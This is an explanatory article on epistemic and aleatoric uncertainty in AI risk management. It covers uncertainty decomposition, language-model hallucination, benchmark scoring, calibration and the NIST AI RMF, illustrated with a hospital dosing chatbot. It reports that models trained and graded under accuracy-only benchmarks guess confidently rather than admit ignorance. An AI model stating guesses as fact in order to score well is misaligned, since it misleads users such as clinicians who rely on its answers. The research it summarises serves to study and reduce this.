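# Epistemic Uncertainty in AI Risk Frameworks

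## What epistemic uncertainty is and where it arises

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more data, more testing or a better model could reduce it. Its counterpart, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from variability or ambiguity in the thing being predicted, and more knowledge would not remove it. The distinction has a long history in probability and engineering, and machine-learning researchers adopted it widely from about 2017. Epistemic uncertainty matters for AI risk because an organisation that uses a language model often cannot tell whether a particular answer is right, or how often or how badly the model will go wrong over months of use.

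### Chance and ignorance

The words *aleatoric* and *epistemic* come from the Latin *alea*, a roll of the dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. If she is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, her remaining doubt about whether it will rain is aleatoric. If her best estimate is 20% but she has hardly any data, her forecast sounds more decisive even though she knows less, and her doubt about the figure itself is epistemic.

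*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses a pack of cards as another example. The chance of drawing the ace of spades is 1 in 52 if the pack is complete and standard, but an unknown pack might have jokers, duplicates or missing cards. Each card seen reduces the uncertainty about what the pack contains, though the next draw is still a matter of chance even when the contents are fully known.

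Behind this distinction is an older one from the economist Frank Knight (1921), who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* reserved "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that cannot. Knight classified uncertainty by whether anyone can put a number on it, whereas the epistemic/aleatoric distinction is based on its source. Someone facing the unknown pack could assign a probability to every possible composition, and their uncertainty would still be epistemic.

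Researchers dispute whether such a number means much. Manchingal and colleagues argue that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance, because it can look much the same whether one has weak evidence or none. They prefer to represent ignorance with ranges or sets of probabilities. Most machine-learning work still expresses both kinds of uncertainty as ordinary probabilities.

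The boundary also depends on the observer. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a die roll is deterministic given enough microscopic information, and counts as chance only in models too coarse to track that information. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, an influential engineering paper, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric ("aleatory" in engineering) if not. On this view, classifying uncertainty means choosing which parts of it to try to reduce.

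A report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, relays the opinion that an ambiguous label for an uncertainty is unimportant if it doesn't change the conclusions relevant to the decision. By contrast, the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* describes a methodology used by earthquake-hazard analysts that keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate throughout and shows users the epistemic part in full, although this means spending much of the analysis on uncertainty. The positions are compatible because the source of the uncertainty matters to someone deciding whether to pay for more testing but may not matter to someone who must act immediately.

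### An answer and a system

A hospital might let its staff ask questions of a chatbot built on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce replies piece by piece. If a nurse asks what dose of an antibiotic to give a patient, the nurse needs to know whether the chatbot's answer is right for that patient. Not knowing this is uncertainty about an answer. The hospital's managers face uncertainty about the system, because they need to know how often the chatbot gives wrong doses and how dangerous those doses are. In AI governance, the hospital is called the deployer, the organisation that uses a model, and the organisation that trained the model is called the developer.

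A hospital can have little of one kind of uncertainty and a great deal of the other. Suppose pharmacists check 10,000 of the chatbot's doses and find 200 wrong. The managers now know the error rate, 2%, rather precisely, but the nurse is hardly better off because nothing shows which doses are wrong. Now suppose the chatbot attaches a trustworthy confidence score to every answer, but the hospital has tested it on only 50 questions. Even if all 50 answers were right, the true error rate could be nearly 6% at the 95% confidence level, and that bound holds only if the 50 questions are representative of future questions.

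In structural engineering, for example, wind loads on a building are random, but engineers estimate the statistics of the wind from historical records. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* therefore describes their models of aleatory uncertainty as "inherently epistemic". The hospital's managers may likewise reasonably treat the next error as a matter of chance at a rate of 2%, while remembering that the rate is an estimate. For the nurse, the same error is not a matter of chance, because checking the drug reference would settle it.

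A risk framework is a standard, law or company policy that sets out how to identify, assess and treat the risks of AI. The main ones are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the European Union's AI Act, and developers' own safety frameworks.

### Putting numbers on the split

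For a single answer, there is a standard way to divide the uncertainty. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For a yes/no question where "yes" has probability $p$,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. Now suppose that several models $m$ all fit the available data, and that one does not know which of them is right. The total uncertainty about the answer $y$ then splits in two:

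$$\underbrace{H[p(y)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\big[H[p(y\mid m)]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. Epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the answer and the model, which is how much learning which model was right would reduce uncertainty about the answer, on average.

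Let the question be whether a proposed dose is safe, and let two models be equally plausible.

| Probability of "safe" under each model | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The top and middle rows both have an average of 0.5, which corresponds to 1 bit of entropy, so the average alone cannot distinguish them. In the top row, each model alone has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, so finding out which one is right would remove the other 0.53 bits. In the middle row, every model gives a probability of 0.5, so finding out which one is right would not reduce the uncertainty.

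### Where the definitions conflict

In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) use the bottom row of the table to show that respectable definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict one another. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between plausible models, as in the formula, it is at its maximum here. If it depends on how many models remain plausible, as in the axioms that Wimmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, it is close to zero, because the data have ruled out all but two. Other researchers define it by distance from the training examples, which the row does not give enough information to determine.

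Defining aleatoric uncertainty raises a similar problem. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will leave some error, however much data one collects. Researchers who define aleatoric uncertainty as the error that remains under the best model of the chosen type must count this error as aleatoric. Others call it epistemic because a curved model would remove it.

Aleatoric and epistemic estimates also tend to move together in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues report that Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The estimates labelled aleatoric were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting inputs unlike the training data, which is supposed to be a task for epistemic estimates. These results are good evidence against the estimators but weaker evidence against the concepts, since two distinct quantities can be correlated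 or hard to measure separately.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the trouble comes from using two labels for too many quantities. It finds "aleatoric" used for the entropy that would remain in the predictions after unlimited data, the spread in the training data, the spread in the evaluation data, and the aleatoric term of the formula above. It finds "epistemic" used for the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring, the entropy of the model's parameters, and the mutual-information term. These quantities can coincide in special cases but generally do not. In simulations simple enough for the right answer to be known, the mutual-information term computed from little data could be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove.

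*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes a replacement that starts from a decision and the losses that follow from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, given one's present beliefs. This equals the variance if the loss is squared error, and entropy if it is the logarithmic penalty common in machine learning. The reducible part is the amount by which the expected loss would fall with new data, and it has no definite value until someone specifies how the data will be gathered. This approach suits the hospital because an overdose may kill while a slightly low dose may only need correcting the next day, a difference that entropy ignores. However, it requires someone to write the losses down. The paper also warns that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust it, and that checks against an outside source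 of truth remain crucial.

Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on how the data are gathered. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty (what more training data would remove) and the usual measure (the mutual-information term) cannot both be right. The proof uses a small example in which inputs are of type 0 or type 1, and all the training data are of type 0. Type 0 labels are fair coin flips, while every type 1 label equals a hidden bit. A learner has exactly 1 bit of uncertainty about the label of a type 1 input, and the mutual-information measure counts all of it as epistemic because knowing the hidden bit would remove it. Yet a billion more type 0 examples would not reduce this uncertainty, while a single type 1 example would eliminate it.

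The hospital can easily be in the same position. If its records come from adult wards, it may learn nothing about doses for newborns by checking more of them. Including a small share of relevant cases may not be enough. In a noisy version of the example, Young showed that if 1 training case in 10,000 is of the relevant type, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains after the first 5,000 cases. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from a different source would reduce. Even if "reducible" in the textbook definition means reducible by some data or other, a claim that uncertainty is reducible is incomplete unless it specifies the data.

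### What changes with a language model

The entropy formula needs several plausible models, but the hospital has only one, with a single set of weights (the numbers fixed by training). The epistemic term is therefore exactly zero, however little the training text contained about the drug. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* that this zero means a single fixed model cannot express epistemic uncertainty in this formula, not that the model has none. Training several models would let the formula measure how much their predictions differ, but each added model requires more computation, so most research on language models has turned to approximations that require less.

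Entropy computed over strings of text also counts different wordings of the same instruction, such as "500 mg twice a day" and "500 mg every twelve hours", as different outcomes. A request for a patient leaflet has thousands of acceptable replies, so high entropy there doesn't indicate a problem. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call the two-way split "too crude" for language models. They trace variation in the output to four places, each of which a developer would fix differently: the prompt, the model's parameters, the probabilities the model assigns to each next piece of text, and the procedure that picks one piece from those probabilities.

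The nurse's question also left out the patient's weight and kidney function, which the right dose may depend on. Without them, any of several doses could be right, and no amount of training would reveal which patient this is. That makes the uncertainty look aleatoric, but the nurse could reduce it in a few seconds by typing in the weight. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) presents this as the central puzzle about chatbots, because the uncertainty is reducible as long as there is a useful follow-up question to ask and becomes irreducible when the chatbot stops asking.

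Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose to settle the matter by definition. Epistemic uncertainty, for them, is whatever an experiment can reduce, and an experiment may be a question to the user as well as a change to the model. If $x$ is the question as typed and $c$ is some further context, the uncertainty that the context would remove is

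$$H[p(y\mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_c\big[H[p(y\mid x,c)]\big].$$

This is the earlier formula with the context in place of the unknown model. If $c$ ranges over possible patient weights, the result measures how much the dose depends on the missing weight. If $c$ ranges over phrasings of the instructions, or worked examples in the prompt, the result measures the model's sensitivity to those. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the scheme to criticise earlier work by Hou and colleagues, which measured how much answers varied across possible clarifications of a question. Hou and colleagues called this variation aleatoric because it came from the input, but also recommended that the system ask the user to clarify the question.

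The scheme has limits, several of which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge. Someone must think of a source of uncertainty before the formula can measure it, and testing the alternatives can take substantial resources. Critics in Knight's tradition object that nobody can list every possible outcome in advance. The reply is that a language model already assigns some probability to every possible text, so even unforeseen outcomes get some probability. That is true, but it doesn't ensure that they get the right amount, and the reply leaves open how to choose starting probabilities for matters outside the model's knowledge.

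Vashurin and colleagues address the same problem with different labels. They call uncertainty "epistemic" only if a better model could remove it without any change to the question. They divide the rest, which they call aleatoric, into "specification uncertainty", which could be removed by learning what the user meant, and uncertainty that nothing could remove. Uncertainty due to the patient's missing weight is therefore aleatoric in their scheme and epistemic in the other, though the recommended response in both is to ask the nurse.

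Their experiments suggest that the extra category helps more with naturally ambiguous questions than with passages missing key information. They used groups of small open models, with a larger model generating five possible clarifications of each input, and scored each measure by how often it ranked an incomplete or ambiguous input above a complete one, where 0.5 is chance. On 1,000 pairs of text passages, one of each pair with key information deleted, specification uncertainty scored 0.77 to 0.79, while the ordinary aleatoric term, computed without any clarifications, scored 0.74 to 0.77. On 1,971 trivia questions, more than half of them ambiguous as people had originally asked them, specification uncertainty scored 0.60 to 0.67 and the aleatoric term scored roughly 0.5.

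At spotting wrong answers to clear questions, however, the epistemic term did worse than the residual aleatoric term in all six comparisons, and the undivided total did better than both. A hospital that only wants to flag doubtful doses for a pharmacist may therefore do well enough with the total, but a chatbot that has to choose between answering and asking for the patient's weight needs the two terms separately.

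## Why language models answer when they do not know

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a chatbot by showing it example conversations and rewarding the answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Both stages contribute to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Pretraining leaves gaps in the model's knowledge, and post-training often rewards the model for guessing when it reaches one.

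### Facts seen once or never

Base models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because many documents mention it. A private person's birthday may appear in only one obituary, and a model can't infer it from patterns in other text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

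"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a method from Alan Turing to estimate how common such errors should be. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors and many examples of people saying "I don't know".

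The model has learned that a date follows the words "was born on". If it has no information about the person, its best prediction spreads the probability over all 365 dates, which fairly reflects its ignorance. But to reply, the software picks one date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365. The sentence is still fluent because the model has seen its grammar and format many times.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general bound, which compares writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the model's own probabilities serve to tell them apart. Then

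$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2\times(\text{error rate in sorting}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid replies, $|E|$ is the number of wrong ones, and $\delta$ is a measure of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which pretraining tends to make small. For a birthday that the model cannot have learned, sorting is close to a coin toss, with an error rate near 1/2. There are two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is only about 0.005. The model will therefore be wrong nearly every time.

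Rarity does not explain every hallucination. Web pages and reference lists often mention the same article many times, yet chatbots became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. In another case, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because models process text in chunks rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

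An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala is titled *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A base model that gives each possible birthday a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, but it hallucinates because it states a date anyway. A chatbot, however, can decline to state one. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

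### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training removes many errors, including common misconceptions, and it could also teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it does not fully do so because of how developers grade their models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compete, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

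"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful admission of ignorance could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some factual errors could score 5 or 6.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering pays when

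$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > t.$$

At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and at $t = 0.9$ it loses 9. Under ordinary grading, a model that is 60% likely to be right about a dose would gain 0.6 points on average by answering. With the target at 0.75 it would lose 0.6 points on average, so it should decline to answer.

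Error penalties are an old idea in school examinations and in machine learning. The proposal is new in telling the model the penalty and building it into the benchmarks developers already care about. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It also tests a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers are inconsistent.

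When the questions did not mention scoring, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. It also removed so many errors that the model's average score, with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. At zero penalty, the instructions were always to guess, and the safeguard chose the better of the two answers.

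Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Ordinary grading indisputably rewards guessing, but there is less evidence that this is the main reason chatbots guess. The experiment compared ways of using finished models and did not train any model under different scoring rules. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target. A model that avoids guessing when a test includes a stated penalty for wrong answers might still guess when a nurse asks for a dose.

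### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known early evidence that post-training harms calibration came from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions that require a written answer. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability it gave to the tokens in its answer. Post-training multiplied the number of wrong answers with at least 95% confidence by 10 to 35, with an increase from 50 to 1,768 in Qwen3-8B. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 2 percentage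 points to 26 in Llama-3.1-8B.

These multiples overstate the change, because the post-trained models were also highly confident in many more of their right answers. Even so, the paper's counts imply that among answers with at least 95% confidence, the base models were wrong about 3% to 4% of the time and the post-trained models 11% to 26%. If a hospital had a pharmacist check only the low-confidence answers, up to about a quarter of the unchecked answers could be wrong.

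Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors to changes in the models' weights, because these errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models even without chat formatting in the prompts. But by their counts, removing the formatting eliminated about half of the additional errors in Mistral-7B, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in a Llama model, so the formatting had a larger role than they suggest.

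*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also partly blames the conversational format. It cites Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that chatbots are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when the user supplies it. Another likely cause is the reward model, a program that scores answers during reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes evidence that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, which trains the chatbot to be overconfident.

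The harm seems at least partly reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took models that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained them further on correct answers they had produced. Their average calibration error fell to 3.4 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a version given more reinforcement learning. *BaseCal* (2026) recovers better-calibrated confidence from a post-trained model's internal activations, which suggests that post-training does not erase all information about how likely an answer is to be right.

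### How often current models are wrong

A model's accuracy does not show what it does with the questions it cannot answer. Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA without mentioning any penalty:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |

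The older model, o4-mini, was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead, with 21.8% right against 20.2%. The older model's lead had therefore come from guessing more often.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that counts such guesses against a model. It asks factual questions in fields including health, law and software engineering. A right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and declining to answer 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share in the last column of the table above.

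Accuracy on this test has risen quickly, but the most accurate models still have high hallucination rates. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, 57%, but a net score of only 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of questions it did not get right that it answered wrongly, was therefore about 86%. Claude Fable 5.1 later led the accuracy ranking with 67% and had a net score of 43, which implies 24% wrong answers and a hallucination rate of about 73%.

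In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so newer scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. It therefore gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, or roughly 57% of those it does not get right (its hallucination rate). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of only 4%.

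A low hallucination rate does not make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. On the earlier leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The net score avoids this problem, but it lets one wrong answer cancel one right answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. With a target of 90%, Claude Fable 5.2 would lose about 108 points per 100 questions for its wrong answers and gain only 79 for its right ones. It might decline more often if the instructions stated that penalty.

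Developers' own figures can be harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published at the model's launch in September 2026, listed a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not describe the questions or the scoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the company changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% later the same day and kept revising them. OpenAI told Fortune that its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the available models' performance. Both versions show a large improvement, but a hospital could not work out from either how often the model will be wrong about doses.

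Some kinds of hallucination have nearly disappeared. A Russian news report, Gubailovsky's *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, describes a Stanford study which found that the newest models almost never cite nonexistent works but have become more likely to agree with the user.

Most calibration figures for stated confidence are for older models. *BAS* (2026) reports calibration errors of typically 60 to 90 percentage points on SimpleQA, before any correction, for a group of models that included GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. However, calibration error is different from hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answered wrongly and gave every answer 0% confidence would have no calibration error.

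### Whether a model can know that it does not know

Some researchers deny that language models know anything, including their own limits. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words, in which each step depends only on which continuations are likely. This process produces true and false sentences in the same way. People can notice that they are unsure, look something up or withhold judgement, but on this view a chatbot's "I'm not sure" is just another likely string of words. The researchers conclude that language models "lack metacognition entirely", meaning they cannot monitor their own thinking, and that hallucination is built into how they work.

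No benchmark could settle the philosophical claim that models have no beliefs, but GPT-5-mini's results count strongly against the empirical claim that models cannot track the reliability of their own answers. Without special instructions, the model answered 37% of the SimpleQA questions and got 43% of those right. When told always to guess, it answered almost all of the rest too, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its original answers stayed about the same, it got only about 9% of the additional questions right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

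Larger models show the same ability. When the questions came with a stated one-point penalty for wrong answers, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. Declining questions at random would have moved its score towards zero, so the model must have declined more of the questions it would have got wrong. Even if these models have only learned which sorts of question they tend to get wrong, that is still usable information about their own correctness.

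The probabilities that models produce as they work through a problem can also help predict whether the final answer will be right. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) measured uncertainty at each step in five small open models and trained a simple classifier to make this prediction. On school mathematics problems, the classifier ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one up to 81% of the time, where chance is 50%. It did almost as well using only the first 300 tokens (short pieces of text) of each solution. Uncertainty tended to fall more steeply in correct solutions. On a set of logic puzzles, the results ranged from 80% for one model to barely better than chance for another. Because the classifier was trained on solutions already marked right or wrong, the experiment shows that the information is present but not that the model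 uses it.

Huang and colleagues got less favourable results when they tested semantic entropy, which measures whether repeated answers to the same question agree in meaning. It separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in base models, scoring 0.78 where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.51 after post-training. They also sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, and in 68% of cases the model kept giving the same false answer. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a signal that works in one model will work in another.

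Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that a finished answer encourages users to skip evaluating it, even when it is correct. Improving a model's ability to detect gaps in its knowledge would not remove this concern. A nurse who relied on a chatbot that usually declined to answer when it should might check its remaining answers less carefully.

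## How the NIST framework treats uncertainty

The US standards agency NIST published its general guide to managing AI risks, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, in January 2023. In it, NIST asks organisations to record many of the things they do not know about a system, but does not ask them to use that record when they rank the system's risks.

The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it, but *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that US agencies increasingly treat it as an expected baseline. Colorado's original AI law let companies cite the framework in their defence, though the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. A hospital that wanted to show it had introduced a dosing chatbot responsibly could reasonably start with the framework.

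NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. Under GOVERN, an organisation sets policies and responsibilities. Under MAP, it describes the system and its possible effects, under MEASURE it tests the system, and under MANAGE it decides what to do about the risks. The functions contain 72 subcategories, with labels such as MAP 2.2, each describing in a sentence or two an outcome the organisation should achieve. An online companion, the Playbook, suggests ways to achieve these outcomes, and NIST says organisations can use as many or as few as they like.

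### Two numbers for every risk

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. For the hospital, the event might be a nurse giving a wrong dose on the chatbot's advice, and the magnitude would be how severe the harm to the patient is. The definition does not include a measure of how well either quantity is known.

NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low, and it gives several reasons why measurement can fail. Developers may not disclose how they tested a model, laboratory results may differ from results in real use, and experts have not agreed on reliable metrics. These are gaps in knowledge, so the uncertainty they cause is epistemic, but NIST does not use that term or distinguish lack of knowledge from chance. The word "uncertainty" appears in a few explanatory passages of the framework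 but in none of the 72 subcategories.

Under GOVERN, an organisation largely decides how it will rate risks before anyone has examined a particular system. GOVERN 1.3 has the organisation match its risk management effort to its risk tolerance, which is its readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its goals. NIST leaves the level of tolerance to the organisation. In the Playbook, NIST suggests rating overall risk by multiplying impact by likelihood or combining the two in some other way.

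### Mapping what the system does not know

Under MAP 2.2, an organisation documents the system's "knowledge limits". The framework does not define this phrase, but it refers readers to an earlier NIST report. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways a system can reach such a limit. A question may fall outside the system's subject, as when someone shows an apple to a program that identifies birds. Or the question may fall within the subject but the system's confidence may be too low, as when the picture of the bird is blurred. The dosing chatbot would reach the first kind of limit if a nurse asked about employment law, and the second if the nurse asked about a drug that the training text hardly mentioned.

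The Playbook's advice on MAP 2.2 is mostly about the first kind. NIST's *Map*, the chapter on that function, suggests documenting the settings and conditions outside the system's intended use, testing how people and the system work together, checking that users understand the output, and listing the data and other systems involved. The hospital could write that the chatbot is not for newborns or intensive care and reasonably regard MAP 2.2 as done without finding out which common adult drugs the chatbot tends to get wrong.

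Elsewhere in the same chapter, missing knowledge does affect decisions. NIST suggests that an organisation consider not deploying a system whose risks are prohibitively difficult to map. It also warns that open-ended chatbots on the public internet have many risks that are hard to map, measure and manage, and recommends narrower designs, such as a chatbot that gives templated replies along a fixed path. The hospital could follow this advice by limiting its chatbot to a list of common drugs and a standard form that always asks for the patient's weight, which would leave fewer kinds of question to test.

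NIST's third suggestion is that organisations treat a supplier that prevents or hampers risk-mapping as a sign of increased risk. The hospital did not train its model, and NIST notes that models trained by others can increase "statistical uncertainty". If the developer refused to explain its tests, the hospital would therefore consider the product riskier. This seems to conflict with the warning that an unmeasured risk is not necessarily high, but the two are compatible if a supplier's secrecy is itself evidence of a problem.

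These suggestions are optional, and MAP 5.1 has no equivalent. Under MAP 5.1, the organisation records the likelihood and magnitude of each possible impact. It can base these on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, outside feedback or other data. The Playbook suggests rating impacts on a scale, which may be as simple as red, amber and green, and recommends using the same scale for all the organisation's AI systems. Neither document includes a step for recording how much evidence supports a rating, so an amber rating based on thousands of checked doses looks the same as one based only on discussion in a meeting.

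### Measuring with and without error bars

The framework's most direct request concerning uncertainty is in the introduction to MEASURE, which calls for performance tests "with associated measures of uncertainty". The subcategories do not repeat it, so an organisation working down the tables could miss it.

The subcategory closest to addressing uncertainty is MEASURE 2.5, under which the organisation demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, and documents how far the results generalise. NIST's *Measure*, the corresponding Playbook chapter, suggests assessing the system's "variance" and lists confidence intervals, standard deviation, standard error, bootstrapping and cross-validation as standard approaches.

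This list mixes measures of random variation with measures of epistemic uncertainty. The standard deviation measures how much individual results vary, and it does not shrink as the test grows. If 2% of doses are wrong, the standard deviation is 14 percentage points whether the hospital checks 50 doses or 10,000. The standard error measures how far the observed error rate is likely to be from the true one. It is about 2 percentage points for 50 doses and 0.14 for 10,000. Bootstrapping estimates the same thing by repeatedly resampling the test results and measuring how much the error rate changes. A hospital that reported only the standard deviation would be using one of NIST's suggested methods but leaving out the epistemic uncertainty.

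Even a correct standard error is a guide to real use only if the test questions resemble the real ones. NIST addresses this condition through written documentation. MEASURE 2.5 calls for documenting the limits on generalisability, and the Playbook also suggests recording how the test setting differs from the place of use. If the pharmacists checked only adult doses, for example, the hospital should record that.

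MEASURE 1.1 covers risks that the organisation will not or cannot measure, and the Playbook adds that the organisation should justify each omission. The hospital might record that it has no way to measure whether nurses are gradually losing the habit of checking doses themselves. Such an entry stops later readers from assuming that the system is safe because the records mention no problem.

The framework addresses uncertainty about a single answer mainly in MEASURE 2.6, which requires the organisation to show that the system's remaining risk is within its tolerance and that the system can "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". For the chatbot, failing safely would mean declining to give a dose or sending the nurse to a pharmacist. The Playbook recommends stress-testing the system beyond its known limits and recording the conditions under which it has failed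 safely. As part of monitoring, it also advises organisations to warn users when outputs may be unreliable.

To give such a warning about a particular dose, the hospital needs some sign that the dose is doubtful. Neither MEASURE 2.6 nor the Playbook's advice on it mentions a confidence score or a check that confidence matches accuracy. The hospital could test the chatbot with questions about newborns, see it decline them all, and record a success, even though the same chatbot might still invent a dose for an adult.

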